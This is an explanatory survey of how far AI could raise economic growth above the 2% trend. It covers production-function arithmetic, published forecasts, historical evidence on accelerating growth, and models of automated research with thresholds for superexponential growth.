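# AI and economic growth: how far growth could rise above its trend, and whether faster growth would make the future better

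## How growth is measured and what counts as far above trend

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. In the United States, output per person has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise that rate, because machines may become able to do production and research that now need people. Published estimates of the increase differ by a factor of several hundred. Economists and AI developers also disagree about whether much faster growth would make people's lives better.

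### Output and what goes into it

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year. Statisticians adjust it for rising prices so that years can be compared fairly, and divide it by population to get GDP per person. GDP leaves out much that people value, such as unpaid work at home.

*Growth Outlook* (2023), a paper for the Jackson Hole economic symposium, plots US GDP per person since about 1880 on a ratio scale, where each step up the axis is a doubling. A constant growth rate makes a straight line on this scale, and a line rising at 2% a year fits the whole period well. Growth of 2% a year multiplies output per person by 16 over 140 years. "Trend growth" below means this 2% rate.

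To explain where output comes from, economists use a production function, an equation that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The standard one is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output. K is capital, meaning the machines, buildings and computers, including data centres, that people use to make other things. L is labour, measured in workers or hours. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. Statisticians measure the other three quantities and calculate A as the number that makes the equation balance. Economists usually interpret A as technology and organisation, but it also includes any error in measuring the other three.

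The exponent α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly output responds to capital. If α is one third, doubling capital alone raises output by 26%, and doubling labour alone raises it by 59%. Doubling both doubles output, a property called constant returns to scale. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2020) motivate this property with a thought experiment in which the earth is doubled, with all its workers and machines, and output presumably doubles too. Doubling A also doubles output, but without any extra workers or machines.

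The same exponents determine how income is divided between workers and the owners of capital. In a competitive market, a firm pays a worker what one more worker would add to output, since otherwise another firm would offer more. In this equation that amount is (1−α)Y/L, so total wages are (1−α)Y. The labour share, or the fraction of national income that goes to workers, is therefore 1−α, and the owners of capital receive α. Trammell and Korinek put capital's historical share in developed countries at about one third. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI developer Anthropic, starts from a labour share of 60% today. Notation varies between papers, and *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) attaches α to labour and sets it at 0.7.

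In growth rates the equation becomes a sum. Output per worker grows at the rate of TFP growth plus α times the growth rate of capital per worker. Over long periods capital tends to keep pace with output, because people invest part of what they produce. If both grow at rate g, then g = (TFP growth) + αg, which gives

g = (TFP growth) / (1−α)

With α at one third, each point of TFP growth eventually adds 1.5 points to growth in output per worker. So 2% trend growth consists of about 1.3 points of TFP growth and 0.7 points from the additional capital that TFP growth leads to.

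This multiplier matters when comparing forecasts. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a compendium of published estimates, includes a forecast by the OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation, that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. The OECD economists give the same forecast as 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth, which is roughly the TFP range multiplied by 1.5. If one group forecasts TFP and another forecasts GDP, part of the difference between their figures comes from this multiplier.

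The equation also shows why 10% growth is hard to reach by investment alone. If TFP kept growing at 1.3% a year, output per worker would grow by 10% a year only while capital per worker grew by about 26% a year. The scarce input is workers, and most arguments for very fast growth depend on machines that could replace them or on research that would raise A much faster than people have so far.

### Rates, doubling times and levels

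Because growth compounds, small differences in growth rates lead to large differences in the size of an economy. At 2% a year an economy doubles in 35 years. At 5% it takes 14 years, at 10% a little over 7, and at 30% about 2.6. After thirty years, an economy is 1.8 times its starting size at 2% growth, 4.3 times at 5%, 17 times at 10%, and about 2,600 times at 30%.

Most people have poor intuitions about such rates. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) recommend first deciding how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then working out the rate. If output is to be X times as large after T years, the yearly rate is X^(1/T) − 1. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, more than double the trend. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make the country a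 hundred times as rich as today.

Moll and Imas add that growth will not jump immediately, so reaching a given level of output by a given date requires faster growth later. If output is to double in 15 years but grows at 2% a year for the first five, it must grow at an average of 6.1% a year for the remaining ten.

In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank that AI could help take US GDP from about $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Co-Founder Claims AI Could Add Trillions To U.S. GDP* (2026). That would be average growth of about 10% a year, but AI would account for only about $11 trillion of the $14 trillion increase. The figure comes from the most extreme of the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, where GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI.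 Dividing $44.4 trillion by 1.324 gives a no-AI economy of about $33.5 trillion. The other two scenarios put GDP 1.6% and 8.3% above the no-AI path. Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, so growth in the extreme one has to reach 15% a year by 2030. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and state that they are not predictions. The news report left out that qualification.

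A technology can have a level effect or a growth effect. A level effect makes an economy permanently more productive, but growth rises only while the gain arrives and then returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate itself. One projection in Cunningham's compendium, by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, includes both an 18% gain in productivity spread over ten years and one extra percentage point of growth every year from faster innovation. The 18% gain adds about 1.7 points a year to growth for a decade and nothing after that. The extra point a year adds up to the same 18% after about 17 years and continues to compound.

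### Growth that speeds up

Growth at a constant rate, however high, is exponential. In superexponential growth, the yearly rate keeps rising. The table compares four economies that all start with an output of 100 and grow by about 2% in the first year. Growth in the table compounds continuously, so the values in the exponential column are slightly higher than they would be with yearly compounding.

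| Year | Constant amount: 2 units added each year | Exponential: rate stays at 2% | Superexponential: rate doubles every 20 years | Superexponential: rate rises in proportion to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 120 | 122 | 127 | 125 |
| 20 | 140 | 149 | 178 | 167 |
| 30 | 160 | 182 | 287 | 250 |
| 40 | 180 | 223 | 565 | 500 |
| 50 | 200 | 272 | 1,469 | infinite |

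In the last column, output becomes infinite at a definite date, called a singularity in mathematics. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish the two superexponential cases. In a "Type I" growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date, whereas in a "Type II" explosion output becomes infinite in finite time. Their simplest Type II example is a technology level A whose growth rate equals A^φ, with φ above zero, so that better technology speeds up its own improvement. The singularity arrives after 1/(φg₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate. If growth starts at 2%, that is 50 years with φ = 1, as in the table, and 100 years with φ = 0.5. The date depends heavily on φ, which is difficult to measure.

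The two superexponential columns are also hard to tell apart for forty years, and anyone living in either economy would have little means of knowing which it was. The difference between them is smaller in practice than in the mathematics. Trammell and Korinek point out that basic physics rules out both infinite output and endless exponential growth. An economy could follow one of these curves for a while, until something such as land or energy runs short, and a singularity is best read as the point where the model no longer describes a real economy.

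Trammell and Korinek list two further possibilities that standard growth models allow. AI could lower the growth rate, or it could raise it once to a new constant rate, as the Industrial Revolution did when it took world growth from near zero to over 2% a year.

The usual threshold for "explosive growth" is 30% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, applied it to gross world product, the total output of all countries. Erdil and Besiroglu used a stricter definition, requiring world output in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rapid recovery from a disaster does not count. Steady growth of 30% a year would be explosive but not superexponential, because the growth rate would not rise. The economy in the table's last column grows superexponentially from the start but passes the 30% threshold only in about its final three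 years. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, gives an example that accelerates faster, with growth of 2% in year one, 8% in year five and 25% in year ten.

### The range in dispute

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, is at the low end of the estimates. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise US TFP by no more than 0.71% in total over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports a similar, more recent figure from him of roughly 0.55% for the next decade. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, rounds Acemoglu's effect to a tenth of a point a year and doubts that anyone would notice it. Cunningham's compendium includes similar estimates from other institutions, with 0.15 points a year from the Penn Wharton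 Budget Model and 0.2 from IMF economists writing about Europe. The bank Goldman Sachs's estimate is much higher, at 1.5 points.

Some models produce much higher growth. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated an economy in which machines take over all work within 20 years and found growth of about 18% a year. In GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch AI, growth reaches 30% a year by 2035 under the default settings. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth in the model may exceed 20% once AI does 30% of economically useful tasks, though growth above 30% requires it to do roughly 50 to 70% of them. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

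Some people in the industry predict growth as fast or faster, with less modelling to support their claims. Moll and Imas collect several examples. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of 10 to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed his remark, which Moll and Imas read as meaning growth of 100% a year. Moll and Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively, but they consider growth of 4 to 5% a year a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

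These figures measure different things. Acemoglu's is for TFP, Goldman Sachs's for labour productivity and Epoch AI's for world output. Cunningham lists the 18% and the 30% as growth added by AI, but both are total growth rates, so the added part is two or three points smaller. Shenk calls the gap between Acemoglu's and Korinek's figures 25-fold, but this compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's annual rate. The gap between their annual rates is more than 200-fold.

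An economy of size 100 that stays on trend for ten years reaches 122, and Acemoglu's estimate would add about 1 to that. Annual growth of 5% would take it to 163, 10% to 259, 18% to 523 and 30% to nearly 1,400. Growth of about 5% or more would be far above trend for a country already at the technological frontier. East Asian economies have grown by around 12% a year, but that was at the peak of their catch-up with richer economies.

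We can't tell from these numbers whether faster growth would be good. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 32% above the no-AI path while the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. If GDP without AI is 100 and workers would have received 60 of it, they receive 45% of 132 with AI, which is also about 60. Workers as a group would earn roughly the same, and the owners of capital would take virtually all of the extra output.

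## What the historical record can say about faster growth

No country at the technological frontier, where firms already use the best methods known anywhere, has sustained growth of 10% a year. But the world economy's growth rate has risen about a hundredfold over the past 10,000 years. Forecasters who start from the record of frontier countries tend to expect growth to stay near 2%, while those who start from the long-run world record find a further rise quite plausible. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth comes from this choice of which past cases to compare with, known in statistics as the reference class.

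### The case for the trend

US output per person kept growing at about 2% a year while electricity, cars and computers spread through the economy. People at the time could reasonably have expected any of these to speed up growth, but none did for long. A forecaster who sees AI as one more technology of this kind would expect about 2% again. Growth might have slowed without a steady supply of such inventions, in which case AI may be what keeps the rate at 2%.

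Growth near 10% has occurred only in countries that were catching up. A poor country can copy methods that others spent decades working out, and it can raise capital per worker quickly because it starts with so little. Both advantages shrink as the country approaches the frontier. Japan's growth slowed in this way, and Davidson notes that even China never sustained growth above 10%. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes the resulting forecast, in which population growth slows, poorer countries finish catching up, and the world economy settles at total growth of 2.5% a year or less.

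Economists surveyed about growth up to 2100 gave a mean estimate of 2.1% a year for growth in world output per person, and all of them thought it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. But as Davidson points out, the survey gave them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and nothing earlier, so its designers had in effect chosen the reference class for them.

Even a constant growth rate may be too optimistic. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares a model in which TFP grows by a constant percentage with one in which it grows by a constant amount. The constant-amount model fits the data better across countries and periods, and agrees better with professional forecasts. If TFP rises by the same amount each year, a growth rate of 1.3% a year falls to 0.65% by the time TFP has doubled. But the yearly amount can jump, and *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023)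 dates such jumps to around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

### More people, more ideas

For most of history, growth in output was mainly growth in population. The economist Michael Kremer assembled estimates of world population back to one million BC, and the growth rates below are calculated from them.

| Period | World population at the start (millions) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 | 0.004% |
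| 5000–1000 BC | 5 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.09% |
| 1500–1800 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 | 0.59% |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 | 1.03% |
| 1960–1990 | 3,019 | 1.90% |

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the acceleration with two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until income per person returns to subsistence level, so better technology leads to more people but leaves them no richer. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. A population twice as large therefore produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them because ideas are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use one at the same time.

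With a fixed amount of land, output in the model is Y = A P^β. P is population, and β is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is then A P^(β−1). Setting this equal to the subsistence income y* and solving for population gives

P = (A / y*)^(1/(1−β))

Population therefore grows 1/(1−β) times as fast as technology. If land's share of output, 1−β, is one third, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. Technology itself grows at a rate of cP, where c is the research productivity of one person. Combining the two gives

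growth rate of P = cP / (1−β)

The growth rate is proportional to the number of people, as in the last column of the table in the previous section, where output became infinite after 50 years. Kremer's regression on the historical data supports this. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology when Europeans restored contact around 1500, and they did. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, whose people lacked the boomerang and bone needles. The last inhabitants of Flinders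 Island had died out. Kremer calculates that the four inhabited regions had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order by luck. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on the shape of the population curve, but four or five cases can't separate the effect of population from the effects of other things that come with a large area, such as a wider choice of plants and animals to domesticate.

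### A smooth curve or a few jumps

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fits the same long history, two million years of world output, with three "growth modes", each with a constant growth rate. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. For industry, Hanson estimates a doubling time of 6.3 years. World output was doubling only about every 15 years at the time, which he attributes to an unfinished transition. (A simpler version of his model, with four modes, gives 15 years for industry.) The three-mode model has an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best single hyperbola, the kind of curve that Kremer's equation produces. The three-mode model fits better partly because it has more adjustable parameters.

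Each of Hanson's growth modes is over a hundred times faster than the one before. Another jump of similar size would produce an economy that doubles every one to two and a half weeks. He bases this on only three ratios, and one of them compares human hunters with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. The same method puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed before he published. Growth has not moved towards a doubling time of 6.3 years since then either, because Roodman reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019.

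Roodman himself fitted a single accelerating curve with random shocks. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate of Y = s Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ allows for decay. Growth is exponential if B is zero and superexponential if B is above zero, in which case the curve has a singularity. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The median date for the singularity is 2047, with a standard error of eight years.

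That date deserves little confidence. By the formula in the previous section, a singularity 28 years after 2019 with B at 0.55 requires growth of about 6.5% a year at the start, but the world economy was growing at about half that rate. Davidson makes the same criticism, and his version of the model, which starts from actual recent growth, delays explosive growth by about 40 years. The date also moves later as more data are added. When Roodman stopped his series in 2000, the median was 2031, so 19 more years of history made it 16 years later. An earlier forecast has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and found that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. World population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion, and its growth is slowing.

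Roodman's model also does badly on output per person, the measure that shows the 2% trend. When the model is fitted to that series, its median simulated history explodes by 6600 BC. The model does better on total output, which until recent centuries rose mainly because the population grew.

Hanson and Roodman both rely on numbers that nobody measured. Roodman assumed an income of $400 a year for everyone in 10,000 BC and earlier. To fill the gaps before 1500, he assumed that income rose and fell with population, so income in his series falls after the Black Death, when historians think it rose in Europe. His margin of error for population is 100% in 10,000 BC and still 25% in 1700. Raising or lowering all his output figures by these margins moves the singularity only to 2043 or 2050, but this does not test whether growth accelerated steadily or in steps.

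The population table gives reason to doubt that growth accelerated steadily. Population grew more slowly between AD 1 and 1000 than between 5000 and 1000 BC, although there were many times more people to have ideas. Davidson accepts that growth may not have accelerated at all between 5000 BC and 1500. Roodman's model underestimates growth in the century after 1820 and overestimates it after 1960, as one would expect if the Industrial Revolution was a distinct jump. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth. Karnofsky prompted Davidson's research at the funder Open Philanthropy, where Roodman also worked.

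If growth came in jumps, another jump is possible, but two in 10,000 years are too few to predict when a third would come or how large it would be.

### How the loop broke, and how AI could restore it

Kremer's loop works only if higher output leads to more people. In rich countries this stopped being true in the late nineteenth century, when families began to have fewer children as incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. One common explanation is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. The rest of the world followed later, and births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. Kremer had already included falling birth rates at high incomes in a fuller version of his model, but the simple version fails on recent data. For the 2019 population of 7.7 billion, his regression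 line would give population growth of 4% a year, while the actual rate was about 1%.

After the demographic transition, extra output raised incomes but no longer increased the population. Davidson dates the break to about 1880 and argues that it explains why growth at the frontier stopped accelerating soon afterwards. In Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu says it counts in this theory's favour that it explains both the long acceleration and its end. That is an advantage, though economists added the transition to their models after they knew that growth had levelled off. Ideas may also have become harder to find at about the same time. Davidson thinks this is less likely to be the main cause, but his reasons come largely from growth models, and there is little direct evidence.

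The steady 2% growth that followed is also hard to explain. Roodman shows that when every input in a standard growth model responds to output, growth is almost never constant, and output either speeds up or dies away. Modellers get constant growth by assuming that some input, usually technology or population, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Population doesn't fit this assumption well, since US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while output per person grew steadily. The number of researchers grew much faster than the population and may have made up the difference, but it can't outgrow the population forever. Because there is no agreed explanation for the trend, it is hard to say what would end it.

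Davidson argues that AI could cause explosive growth by repairing the broken link. If machines could do everything that workers and researchers do, firms could spend part of their output on more machines, which would produce more ideas and raise output further. This loop could also run faster than before, because building a data centre takes far less time than the twenty years or so a child takes to become a worker.

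In 2021 Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplied a chance of over 30% that sufficiently capable AI would arrive in time by a chance of over one third that explosive growth would follow. These are lower bounds, and his own overall estimate was about 30%. AI has advanced quickly since then, so his figure for the arrival of such AI now looks too cautious. The historical record is mainly evidence about whether explosive growth would follow.

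### Physical limits

Growth at any constant rate must end eventually. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* illustrates this with today's rate of 2% a year, which would make the economy about 3 × 10^70 times as large in 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. The economy would reach the same size in about 1,700 years at 10% growth and about 620 years at 30%.

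Some readers objected that people can create more value without using more matter, for instance by writing better music. Karnofsky defends his argument in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. For the objection to succeed, such improvements would have to account for an enormous amount of growth over 8,200 years. The arithmetic implies that neither the 2% trend nor explosive growth can be the normal state of an economy over thousands of years.

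This century, energy and land are much tighter limits on growth than the number of atoms. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* estimates that energy use could rise a thousandfold and urban land about a hundredfold. If energy use kept pace with output, a thousandfold rise would allow about 26 years of growth at 30%, or 72 years at 10%. So energy limits don't rule out explosive growth, but they would keep it short unless energy efficiency improved. Epoch AI adds that earlier accelerations, such as the one that came with farming, may also have been short.

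An economy that is growing very fast when it reaches a limit may collapse instead of leveling off. In Roodman's simulation of an economy that uses up natural resources, resources collapsed as growth exploded, and output fell to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, because his equations don't allow for people seeing the shortage coming and adjusting.

### Estimates from a world that needed people

All of these estimates come from economies in which people were indispensable, but the disputed forecasts are about an economy that might not need them. This is what statisticians call an out-of-sample problem, because a parameter that fits the observed cases may have a different value under conditions the data do not include.

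Before about 1880, higher output could increase the supply of labour, but only through births, and few people did research. Since then, research has become a large profession, but higher output no longer increases the number of workers. An economy with full AI automation would combine modern research with a labour supply that spending could expand within months or years. No past economy has had both. Davidson acknowledges that this is a reason to doubt the growth models his argument relies on.

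In the growth equation from the previous section, g = (TFP growth) / (1−α), growth can depend heavily on α. The usual α of one third comes from capital's share of income in the past, when machines still needed people to operate them. If machines took over more of the work, α could rise. With TFP growth held at 1.3% a year, an α of 0.5 would give growth of 2.6%, and an α of 0.9 would give 13%. At an α of 1, the formula divides by zero. We can't tell from past income shares which value would apply.

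Models of explosive growth also extrapolate from the historical record. To predict how fast technology would improve, modellers use estimates of how much harder research becomes as knowledge accumulates. These estimates come from human researchers, whose numbers rose by a few per cent a year, but modellers apply them to AI researchers, whose numbers might double every year or two. AI researchers might run into delays that never mattered when researchers were scarce, such as waiting for physical experiments. They might also find good ideas that people would have missed. The historical estimates don't measure either effect.

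The problem weakens the case for explosive growth more than the case for the trend. If AI remains a tool that people must direct, the economy will still resemble the one that produced the 2% trend, and 150 years of data will be a good guide. The trend becomes less reliable only to the extent that AI replaces people. Economists built models of explosive growth to describe an economy where that happens, and the historical data don't cover such an economy. A forecaster who is unsure whether AI will replace most workers should therefore give the trend substantial weight, without treating it as an upper limit.

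Some of the evidence does not depend on the estimated parameters. Growth has risen far beyond its previous range before. Davidson notes that world growth of 0.3% a year around 1400 was higher than any earlier rate, as was 3% around 1900, so the lack of a precedent for 30% growth does not make it impossible. But the most recent tenfold rise took several hundred years, and a similar rise within a few decades would be faster than any before it. China's growth shows that a very large country can build factories, power stations and cities fast enough for output to grow by nearly 10% a year. However, China had foreign designs to copy, so its example can't show how fast an economy could grow if it had to invent everything first.

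Economists can also check directly whether machines are starting to replace people. William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) applies seven tests to US data, including wages, productivity, capital's share of income and the price of capital. Davidson reports that five showed no sign of approaching explosive growth. The other two showed movement so slow that explosive growth would begin only around 2100. The data end in about 2014, before the current generation of AI, so the results are weak evidence about the present. The tests remain useful because a sustained rise in capital's share of income would probably appear before any jump in GDP.

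## When automated research makes growth accelerate

AI could restore the link between output and ideas only if it did research, or at least a good part of it. Economists describe research with an ideas production function, an equation for how fast new knowledge arrives, given research effort and existing knowledge. Whether automated research would make growth speed up or fade depends largely on one number in this equation, the returns to research.

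### Why steady growth takes ever more research

The economist Paul Romer proposed a simple version in 1990:

new knowledge per year = c R A

A is the stock of knowledge, which stands for the level of technology, R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = c R

Kremer's model in the previous section has the same equation, with the whole population in place of the researchers. In Romer's version, each discovery helps later researchers so much that a fixed number of them can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever. Doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers had risen several times over while growth had stayed near its trend.

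Jones's corrected equation is

growth rate of A = c R^λ / A^b

The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since two teams searching for the same thing find less than twice as much as one team would. The exponent b is above zero, which makes each percentage gain harder than the last. One reason is what economists call "fishing out", where researchers find the easy ideas first. Another is the burden of knowledge, where new researchers have to learn more than their predecessors did before they can add anything.

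Technology can grow at a constant rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. So λ times the growth rate of R must equal b times the growth rate of A, which gives

growth rate of A = r × growth rate of R, where r = λ/b

This r is the returns to research. If λ is 1, technology doubles r times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces growth, but the long-run rate depends on how fast the research workforce expands, which ultimately depends on population growth. With r at one third, TFP growth of 1.3% a year requires research effort to grow by about 4% a year. Each doubling of technology requires an eightfold rise in cumulative research, so growth would fade towards zero if effort stopped growing.

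Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this idea on data from industries, products and firms. They split growth into the effective number of researchers and the productivity of each. Everywhere they looked, the effective number of researchers was rising and their productivity was falling sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Sustaining that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

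Ideas can get harder to find even where the returns to research are high. Chip density has doubled about every two years, which is continuous growth of about 35% a year. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over a little more than forty years, or about 7% a year. Dividing 35 by 7 gives an r of about 5 for chips, far above the one third in the example above.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* on the paper accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by Bloom and colleagues' measure, but questions why that measure should be the benchmark. If technology naturally grows by a constant amount each year, as in Philippon's additive model, researchers who add the same amount as before will seem less productive in percentage terms. But r is still usable, because it only describes how much percentage growth a given increase in effort has produced.

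### When AI does the research

AI changes this picture because better AI is itself a source of research effort. Consider research on AI software, and let A be the software's efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given computer can do. If C is the amount of computing power, the supply of AI labour is C × A. Suppose that AI does a fraction f of the research tasks, called the automation share, and that N human researchers do the rest:

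R = (C A)^f × N^(1−f)

This equation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough machine work can make up for any shortage of human work. A later section drops this assumption.

Now hold C and N fixed and let the software's efficiency double. Research effort rises by a factor of 2^f. With λ at 1, b equals 1/r, so the next percentage gain is 2^(1/r) times as hard. Growth speeds up only if f is greater than 1/r, or

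f × r > 1

If r is 2, AI has to do more than half of the research before growth accelerates. If r is 1.25, AI has to do more than 80%. If r is 1 or less, growth does not accelerate even with full automation. The table shows how long software takes to reach various levels of efficiency when AI does all the research, computing power stays fixed and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Efficiency compared with the start | r = 0.5: each doubling takes twice as long as the last | r = 1: every doubling takes equally long | r = 2: each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last |
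|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 4 times | 36 months | 24 months | 20 months |
| 8 times | 84 months | 36 months | 26 months |
| 32 times | 31 years | 5 years | 34 months |
| 1,024 times | 1,023 years | 10 years | 40 months |
| Infinite | never | never | 41 months |

When r is 0.5, ideas run out faster than the AI researchers improve, and progress keeps slowing. When r is 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. When r is 2, the doubling times shrink from 12 months to 8.5, 6, 4.2 and so on. They add up to a finite total of 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, which is when the singularity occurs.

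In Romer's version, where ideas never get harder to find, each doubling would take half as long as the last. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described this case in 1985, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the singularity arrives after four years. Jones's correction makes this outcome depend on a quantity that economists can try to measure.

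These equations include the cost of running AI workers but not their ability. They could understate the effect, because a more intelligent AI might find ideas that no number of cheaper copies would find. They could also overstate it, because software that costs almost nothing to run might still be poor at work whose results are hard to check.

Progress can continue even when f × r is below 1, because computing power can grow too. If r is 0.5 and all research is automated, computing power growing at 30% a year would keep software efficiency growing at the same rate. But someone has to pay for the computers, so the next step is to include the rest of the economy.

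### Paying for research out of output

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the machines that do research are capital, which people buy by saving part of output. This restores the loop from output to ideas and back. In the notation used here, a singularity occurs if

γ = [σ / (1−α)] × [f × r] > 1

α is the fraction of tasks in goods production that machines perform, and σ measures how strongly technology raises output. In the standard production function, σ is 1.

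Philip Trammell found and corrected an error in the proof in their published chapter. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, presents a shorter proof that he obtained from OpenAI's model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The condition stayed the same. In the new proof, γ can be interpreted as a "loop gain", the factor by which an improvement grows or shrinks on one trip around the loop. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises capital by σ/(1−α) per cent, and 1% more capital eventually raises technology by f × r per cent. If the product of these two effects is above 1, each round of feedback is larger than the one before.

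A singularity can therefore occur when production and research are both only partly automated. If machines do half of all production tasks and half of all research tasks, and r is 2, then γ is 2σ, so any σ above 0.5 is enough.

### Three kinds of research in one economy

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to an economy with three research sectors. Software research makes AI run more efficiently, hardware research provides more computing power per dollar, and general research improves technology in the rest of the economy. A fourth sector produces goods and services. They use "explosive" for what this report calls superexponential growth, so their thresholds mark where growth starts to accelerate, which may be long before it reaches 30% a year.

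The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI improves software and chips, which increases the supply of AI labour. In the economic loop, AI raises output by producing goods or doing general research, and people invest part of the extra output in more computers.

A stripped-down version of the model is enough to derive the condition for superexponential growth. Suppose that investment in computers is a fixed share of output. The growth rate of AI labour, G, is then the sum of three growth rates, those of software efficiency, computing power per dollar, and output. AI labour that grows at rate G raises research effort in each sector by f × G, and so raises that sector's technology by r × f × G. General research raises TFP, and output then rises by 1/(1−α) times as much, the multiplier from the first section. Automated production adds its own f × G to output growth. If these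 contributions add up to more than G, AI labour grows faster than the growth that produced it, and the loop accelerates. Using S for software, H for hardware, A for general research and Y for production, the condition is

rS·fS + rH·fH + [rA/(1−α)]·fA + fY > 1

With the estimates that Davidson and colleagues use, it becomes

1·fS + 5·fH + 0.53·fA + fY > 1

The weight of 5 on hardware matches the returns calculated above from Moore's law. The weight of 0.53 on general research corresponds to an r of about 0.32 divided by a labour share of 60%.

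| Sector | Weight in the condition | Automation needed if no other sector is automated |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | 5 | 20% |
| Software research | 1 | about 100% |
| Production of goods and services | 1 | about 100% |
| General research | 0.53 | not possible |

If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, the weights add up to 7.53 and the threshold is 1/7.53, or about 13% of tasks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, that automating a hardware research task has about ten times the impact of automating a production task. But the condition implies that it has five times the impact. Ten is roughly the ratio between the impacts of automating hardware research and general research.

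The last row of the table helps explain why Trammell and Korinek found in their survey that automating research alone might not transform growth, whereas automating production would do so under almost any standard assumptions. Even if AI did all general research, it would contribute only 0.53, and the economy would need another 0.47 from elsewhere. Automating either about half of production or a tenth of hardware research would supply it.

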